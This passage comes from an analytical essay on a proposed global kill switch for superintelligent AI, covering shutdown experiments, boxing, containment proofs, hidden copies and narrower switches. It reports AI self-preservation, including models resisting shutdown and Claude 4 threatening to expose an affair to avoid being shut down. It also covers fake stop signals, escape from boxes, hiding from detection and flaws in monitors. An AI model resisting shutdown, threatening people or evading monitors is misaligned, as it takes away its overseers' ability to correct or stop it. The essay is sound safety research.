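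It is unclear whether training will produce such agents. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that human override hinders almost any goal that an AI treats as settled, but concedes that a corrigible AI would be an exception. Thorstad adds that the technical solutions can make an AI considerably less capable, which gives developers a reason not to use them.

### How current models respond

Current models usually stop when someone with clear authority tells them to, but not always. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) ran 63,000 tests on seven models and let the models check whether each shutdown request was genuine. Across three kinds of software work, the models failed to comply in 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4% of cases. The highest rate for any one model was 11.7%, which rose to 47.5% when that model couldn't check requests. Some models continued even after confirming that a request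 was genuine, often to finish the task.

Biyani and colleagues also planted fake stop requests in the data that models read, again giving the models no way to verify them. One model that rarely ignored genuine requests stopped for 26 of 32 fake ones. This supports Wittkotter and Yampolskiy's insistence on authentication, since an AI that obeys any stop order is easy to sabotage.

Clear instructions can also make models more likely to accept shutdown. Thorstad discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which three of the thirteen models tested resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to allow shutdown cut this to 0% and 2% in two of them, but only to 72% in the third. A stronger instruction cut the third model's rate to 2%, and researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining the request better.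 But in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, Lee, Kim and Park (2026) found that stop signals placed in the surroundings of agents already doing harm worked only some of the time, and that success depended heavily on the model.

None of these experiments tests deterrence, because nobody threatened the models with punishment for refusing. Their resistance also looks more like persistence with a task than fear of death. An experiment with Anthropic's Claude 4, which Thorstad also describes, comes closer. The model learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and it threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. This was one staged scenario, but the model responded to a planned shutdown by making a threat, which is one of the responses Wittkotter and Yampolskiy fear from an ASI.

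The low refusal rates are weak evidence of how an ASI would behave. The tested models had little to gain by refusing, and they might have recognised some of the tests as tests. An ASI could have far more to gain, and it could comply until refusal was likely to succeed.

### If the ASI is sentient

Wittkotter and Yampolskiy warn that treating a sentient ASI (one capable of feelings or experiences) as a slave might provoke a rebellion like that of Spartacus. They hope that a respectful relationship would persuade it to accept the law voluntarily. In the February 2022 revision, they add that parts of their scheme could be unethical if the ASI is sentient, but they argue that people have no choice because they don't know what it will be, and that giving it freedom from the start would be irresponsible.

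Wittkotter and Yampolskiy propose a compromise in which the ASI must first convince people that it is self-aware, sentient and much better at making decisions than a comparable human. People would then ask it how it wants to be treated and could gradually give it more freedom, but they would keep the power to kill it throughout.

The prospect of freedom might strengthen deterrence by giving an ASI more reason to obey. But there is no agreed test for sentience, and a persuasive ASI might pass one without feeling anything. An ASI that suffered but made poor decisions would not qualify for freedom. Requiring competence is sensible when the question is whether to free an ASI, but it is a strange condition for protecting one from suffering. A global kill would also erase sentient ASIs that had broken no law. Shelters could save them, which is a good reason to build shelters even if they weaken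 the threat.

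## Could a superintelligence that has spread be removed?

The threat and the last resort both depend on the erasure working. By the time anyone sends the Kill-ASI signal, the ASI may be on a large share of the world's computers. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy plan for this because they expect an ASI to escape any box. Hobson replies that removing an ASI that has spread is harder than keeping it boxed. He thinks boxing strongly favours the defender because even a carelessly built box is far simpler than the whole world, and complexity helps the attacker.

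### Boxes, including the proposal's own

The argument against confining an AI in a box is largely that the people guarding it could be persuaded to let it out. An AI in a sealed metal cage would be harmless but useless, so somebody has to talk to it. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, cite an experiment by Yudkowsky, who played the AI in text conversations and persuaded some of his guards to release him. The experiment doesn't show how guards would do against an AI that may answer only yes or no, a restriction Yampolskiy had suggested in 2012.

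Yampolskiy became more pessimistic about confining AI. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, listed confinement among the most promising measures for the medium term. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, concluded that nobody could contain a powerful AI and that even turning one off may not be possible. He and Wittkotter proposed the kill switch the following year. Their proposal is compatible with the 2020 paper if the switch is only meant to improve the odds, since that paper allows for "safer" AI while denying that anyone can make it completely safe.

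Wittkotter and Yampolskiy still rely on boxes, though. In *Principles for new ASI Safety Paradigms*, the virtual machine on each device is a box, and the ASI software inside it can't read the programs that people use. ASI Shelters are boxes too. If an ASI can escape from one laboratory with experts on guard, it can presumably escape from one of several billion virtual machines. The watchdogs outside might notice, a safeguard that most boxes lack. But a shelter doesn't have that backup, because the global kill deliberately spares it, and an ASI could break out afterwards, when people thought the threat was over.

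A box protects the world only from the AI inside it, so a single developer who doesn't use one could still let a superintelligence spread. People could use boxes first and keep the switch in case a box fails. But Hobson's preference for boxes seems sound as advice on where to spend the next year of effort, because a laboratory can build one without getting every government to agree.

### What the impossibility results rule out

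Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Alfonseca and colleagues use this result about the halting problem to prove a similar one about harm.

No checker can tell, for every program and input, whether running the program on that input would harm people. Such a checker could be used to solve the halting problem, which is impossible. For any program T and input I, someone could write a new program that first runs T on I, sealed off from the world, and then does something harmful. The new program does harm if and only if T stops, so checking it for harm would reveal whether T stops. Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as blocking a program when there is reason to predict harm and letting it run otherwise, so perfect containment is impossible too. To apply this to a superintelligence,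 they assume that it can run any program, on input as complicated as the state of the world.

Wittkotter and Yampolskiy answer that such results concern protections inside the ASI's own code, but the checker in this proof is an outside guard, much like a watchdog. They also answer that people can trigger a switch without predicting anything, which the proof doesn't rule out.

A more general reply, *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, points out that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, whereas engineers write particular ones. A program that prints one harmless sentence and stops is predictable, and researchers have formally verified an operating system. Developers could in principle build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines.

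Yampolskiy had anticipated this, arguing that people will probably get whichever general AI is easiest to build. He estimated at most about a 9% chance that the first general AI would come from people who had designed it for safety from the start, even if safety researchers were ten times as productive as everyone else. He based this on attendance at a leading machine learning conference, which drew about 10,000 people, and at a safety workshop there, which drew up to 100. Conference attendance is a weak basis for that estimate, and an AI built by careless people is still a particular program. But the practical worry remains, because developers of neural networks mostly can't tell from the weights what a network will do.

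Yampolskiy's proof that complete control of an AI is impossible uses the order "Disobey!". An AI that obeys this order has disobeyed, and one that disobeys it has also failed to follow an order, so no AI can follow every order. The proof is correct but has little to do with kill switches, because the order "shut down" contains no such contradiction. His doubts about turning an AI off rest on the familiar argument that it would resist, which is a reason to expect trouble but not a proof. Haider, who argues that complete containment is unattainable, similarly defines complete control as full predictability and total adherence to safety requirements, but a kill switch can be useful without meeting that standard.

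The problem of prediction returns when an ASI writes software for people. *Principles* requires every such program to be stored in a repository and certified before use, but makes validation optional. A certificate that only records a hashcode shows that the program hasn't changed since it was certified, so a program that was dangerous from the start would still pass. If the certificate is supposed to mean that the program is harmless, the certifier faces the harming problem, and the ASI that wrote the program may be trying to cheat.

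The theorem rules out a checker that is right about every program, but not one that approves only what it can verify and rejects everything else, including a lot of harmless software. People could also require the ASI to submit a proof with each program, since checking a proof is much easier than finding one. The hard part is deciding what to prove, because it is easy to state formally that a program never writes outside its own folder, but not that it never helps anyone hurt people. Alfonseca and colleagues note that formal verification works for restricted classes of programs, such as those for scheduling trains, but they doubt that software under such restrictions could help with epidemics or poverty, which are roughly the problems for which people would want an ASI.

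### Noticing the ASI and deciding to fire

Someone has to know that an ASI is present before sending the kill signal. Hobson expects an ASI to do nothing obvious until it is confident that discovery no longer threatens it, by which time the signal would be too late. *Principles* nearly agrees, calling reliable detection on unprepared devices "most likely impossible". It relies instead on prepared devices, where hidden detectors might catch the ASI breaking a rule.

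One advantage of the design is that people wouldn't need to find the ASI, because the signal goes to every device at once. They would need only good evidence that a hostile ASI existed somewhere. That evidence might come from a mistake the ASI made before it was strong enough to hide well. AI agents far from superintelligent have already escaped their intended controls and compromised another company's systems, as Axios reported in 2026.

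Another problem is that a machine could act before people had time to respond, as the mathematician Norbert Wiener and later the computer scientist Vernor Vinge argued. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy agree in the case of an ASI with access to weapons of mass destruction. In other cases, they hope stricter product safety would limit the initial damage and give people time to respond.

How sure should leaders be before they fire? Suppose firing costs F in lost services and disruption, whether or not the alarm is real. Let L be the loss if a hostile ASI goes unstopped, p the chance that there is one, and s the chance that the switch removes it. On average, firing is worthwhile if:

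p × s × L > F

If L is 1,000 times F, leaders should use the switch once p exceeds 0.2% if it works half the time, but wait until p exceeds 10% if it works one time in a hundred. An unreliable switch therefore gives leaders a reason to hesitate, and the ASI can use the delay to spread further.

*Principles* calls for a decision process that an ASI can't taint and that nobody can block or sabotage politically, but doesn't describe one. The voting rule matters a great deal. Suppose there are five states, each with an 80% chance of recognising a real threat and a 1% chance per year of a false alarm. If all five must agree, they respond to a real threat only 33% of the time. If any one of them can trigger the kill switch, there is about a 5% chance of a mistaken global kill every year. Requiring three votes out of five gives a 94% response rate and a false-kill risk of about one in 100,000 per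 year. These figures assume that the states make independent judgements, so an ASI could defeat the three-vote rule by feeding the same false evidence to all five.

Similar questions are still open for more recent proposals. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett and Scher (2025) ask who should control an off switch, what the chain of command should be, and how many false alarms are acceptable. They also observe that evidence of AI risk that convinces some people leaves others entirely unmoved. Hobson fears that an ASI would try to sway public opinion, but people would be divided even without that. Hobson adds that an ASI could still reach the few people who took precautions through a stranger in the street with an unsecured smartphone.

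Governments could reduce the role of public opinion in a crisis by agreeing beforehand on the conditions for firing. But the public would have to accept that arrangement through years in which nothing happened.

### Old devices and offline copies

Wittkotter and Yampolskiy recognise that legacy devices and old storage media are a problem. They want people to retrofit as many as possible, identify in advance the ones that can't be retrofitted, and destroy those. The AI researcher Hugo de Garis had objected that an ASI would move its code over the network to a safer machine. They answer that if cleaned devices stay clean, people will eventually destroy or secure every hiding place.

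Hobson replies by listing places where an ASI's data could be hidden. Nobody can remotely erase a disconnected hard drive, because erasing it takes power. The data could also be on paper, on photographic film, in the fine structure of a 3D-printed object, on a Mars rover, or on a small solar-powered circuit board that a now-dead farmer once used to count sheep. In a passage that Hobson quotes, Wittkotter and Yampolskiy suggest using drones and robots to help find and destroy the remaining devices. Hobson points out that an ASI could use such robots too.

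The arithmetic supports Hobson. If the world has 20 billion devices and 99.9% of them are prepared, 20 million are not. Suppose each unprepared device independently has some small chance of holding a complete copy of the ASI. For even a 50% chance that no copy survives, each device's chance of holding one must be below about one in 29 million. Loose disks and memory sticks could also hold copies.

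But a copy of an ASI has to be running to do anything, and today's large models need much more powerful hardware to run than to store. A neural network with a trillion parameters, the size of some models that developers have published, takes up about 500 gigabytes even when compressed to half a byte per parameter. An ordinary portable disk can store that much, but a phone has only around 10 gigabytes of working memory, and a typical laptop has 16 or 32. Running the model at a useful speed takes a server with several AI chips or a very expensive workstation. After a global kill, most surviving copies of a system like this would stay inactive until somebody, or some other program, loaded them onto a powerful machine.

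This makes the dead farmer's circuit board much less worrying than it sounds, at least for now. It also suggests that securing the machines able to run an ASI matters more than reaching all 20 billion. Hobson thinks the key insights for building a similar ASI might fit on a postcard, but anyone who found the postcard might still need a data centre to use them. But nobody knows how little hardware an ASI could run on. A human brain uses about 20 watts, so physics evidently permits a lot of intelligence in a small device.

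Open-weight models, whose weights developers publish for anyone to download, make removal harder. Once thousands of people have copied the files, the developer can't recall them. A dangerous model wouldn't need to hide, and its owners might refuse to delete it. Hobson expects that attempts to censor data by law would lead people to share it out of perversity. Yampolskiy quotes a related argument that even a provably safe AI wouldn't be enough, because somebody could remove its safety features and distribute an altered version that couldn't be recalled. Barnett and Scher ask how far AI can proliferate before an off switch becomes infeasible, and suggest testing for this before a model's release.

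### Would the world install it?

Hobson's central objection is that a civilisation incompetent enough to need the kill switch couldn't build it. A "hypothetical hypercompetent civilization" might be able to coordinate well enough to build all this infrastructure, but it wouldn't be stupid enough to create a hostile AI and let it loose on the internet.

This argument is strong but not conclusive. A world could agree on a hardware standard and still fail to refrain from building dangerous AI. Countries that compete fiercely over AI still use the same Wi-Fi standards, and a single reckless developer could ruin an otherwise competent civilisation. However, the kill switch requires cooperation from nearly every manufacturer, government and computer owner, whereas stopping dangerous AI development requires it from far fewer companies and states. If people can't secure that more limited cooperation,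 they seem unlikely to get the kill switch adopted.

Wittkotter and Yampolskiy's best answer is that the hardware would also protect buyers from viruses, ransomware and spyware, so they would have a reason to want it today. They also think people could add watchdogs to many existing machines through a cable or connector.

That may be true of the watchdogs, but it is much less true of the part that receives the Kill-ASI signal, which gives the buyer no benefit before an emergency and adds the risk of a false lockdown. The market on its own would probably produce the watchdogs and leave out the switch. Governments would have to require the switch, and they would be tempted to exempt their own military and intelligence computers, which include some of the most powerful in the world, because foreigners would help control the signal.

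Replacement would also take a long time. If every new device had the hardware from tomorrow, and a fifth of the remaining old devices went out of use each year, reaching 99.9% coverage would take 31 years. Windows 11 is a smaller example. Microsoft made a security chip a requirement for it in 2021, and four years later hundreds of millions of PCs were still running Windows 10. Barnett and Scher think that AI smarter than the smartest humans might arrive in the 2020s or 2030s. Retrofits could shorten the wait, but only if owners agreed to install them.

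### Narrower switches

Later proposals mostly don't try to reach every device. The simplest are switches that companies build for their own systems. OpenAI uses an AI monitor that alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. Staff must pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. Salesforce's switch blocks the credentials that an agent needs, for a single request or for a whole company account. These precautions are sensible and available now, but they depend on the company still controlling the machines, accounts or credentials that the agent uses, so they would do little to stop a copy running on somebody else's server. They can also have flaws. Axios reports that the research nonprofit METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, only some of which Anthropic has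 patched.

Other proposals focus on computing power. HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* describes a plan to control AI through its physical hardware. Large collections of AI chips are easier to detect and count than software, people can deny others access to them, and few companies make them. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, proposed AI chips that run only with a valid licence. Like Wittkotter and Yampolskiy's deadman switch, this would stop a chip when its authorisation runs out, but it would affect only AI chips, not phones and other devices. Existing versions of the technology would need stronger protection against determined attackers, and the countries with access to the chips would still have to coordinate.

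*An AI 'Kill Switch'*, by the campaign group ControlAI, combines a cap on computing power with safety procedures. ControlAI expects the cap to leave 99% of useful AI development unaffected. Barnett and Scher's broader "Off Switch" consists of the technical, legal and institutional means for a legitimate authority to halt dangerous AI development and use everywhere, for decades if necessary. It would have several levels, so that governments could respond to a limited danger without stopping everything. Barnett and Scher admit that nobody has yet produced a detailed design, and they consider persuading the main decision makers the hardest part.

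These plans are more practical than Wittkotter and Yampolskiy's because they involve far fewer machines and can work before an ASI exists. But they would become less effective if developers learned to build dangerous AI with much less computing power, which is why Barnett and Scher prioritize tracking how much the leading systems need.

None of them contains a worked-out method for removing an AI that has copied itself around the world. Barnett and Scher list this as a research question, and suggest that computer worms might be a useful analogy and that checking customers' identities might help. The history of worms isn't encouraging. Conficker appeared in 2008, a month after Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw it exploited, and it was still on hundreds of thousands of computers ten years later.
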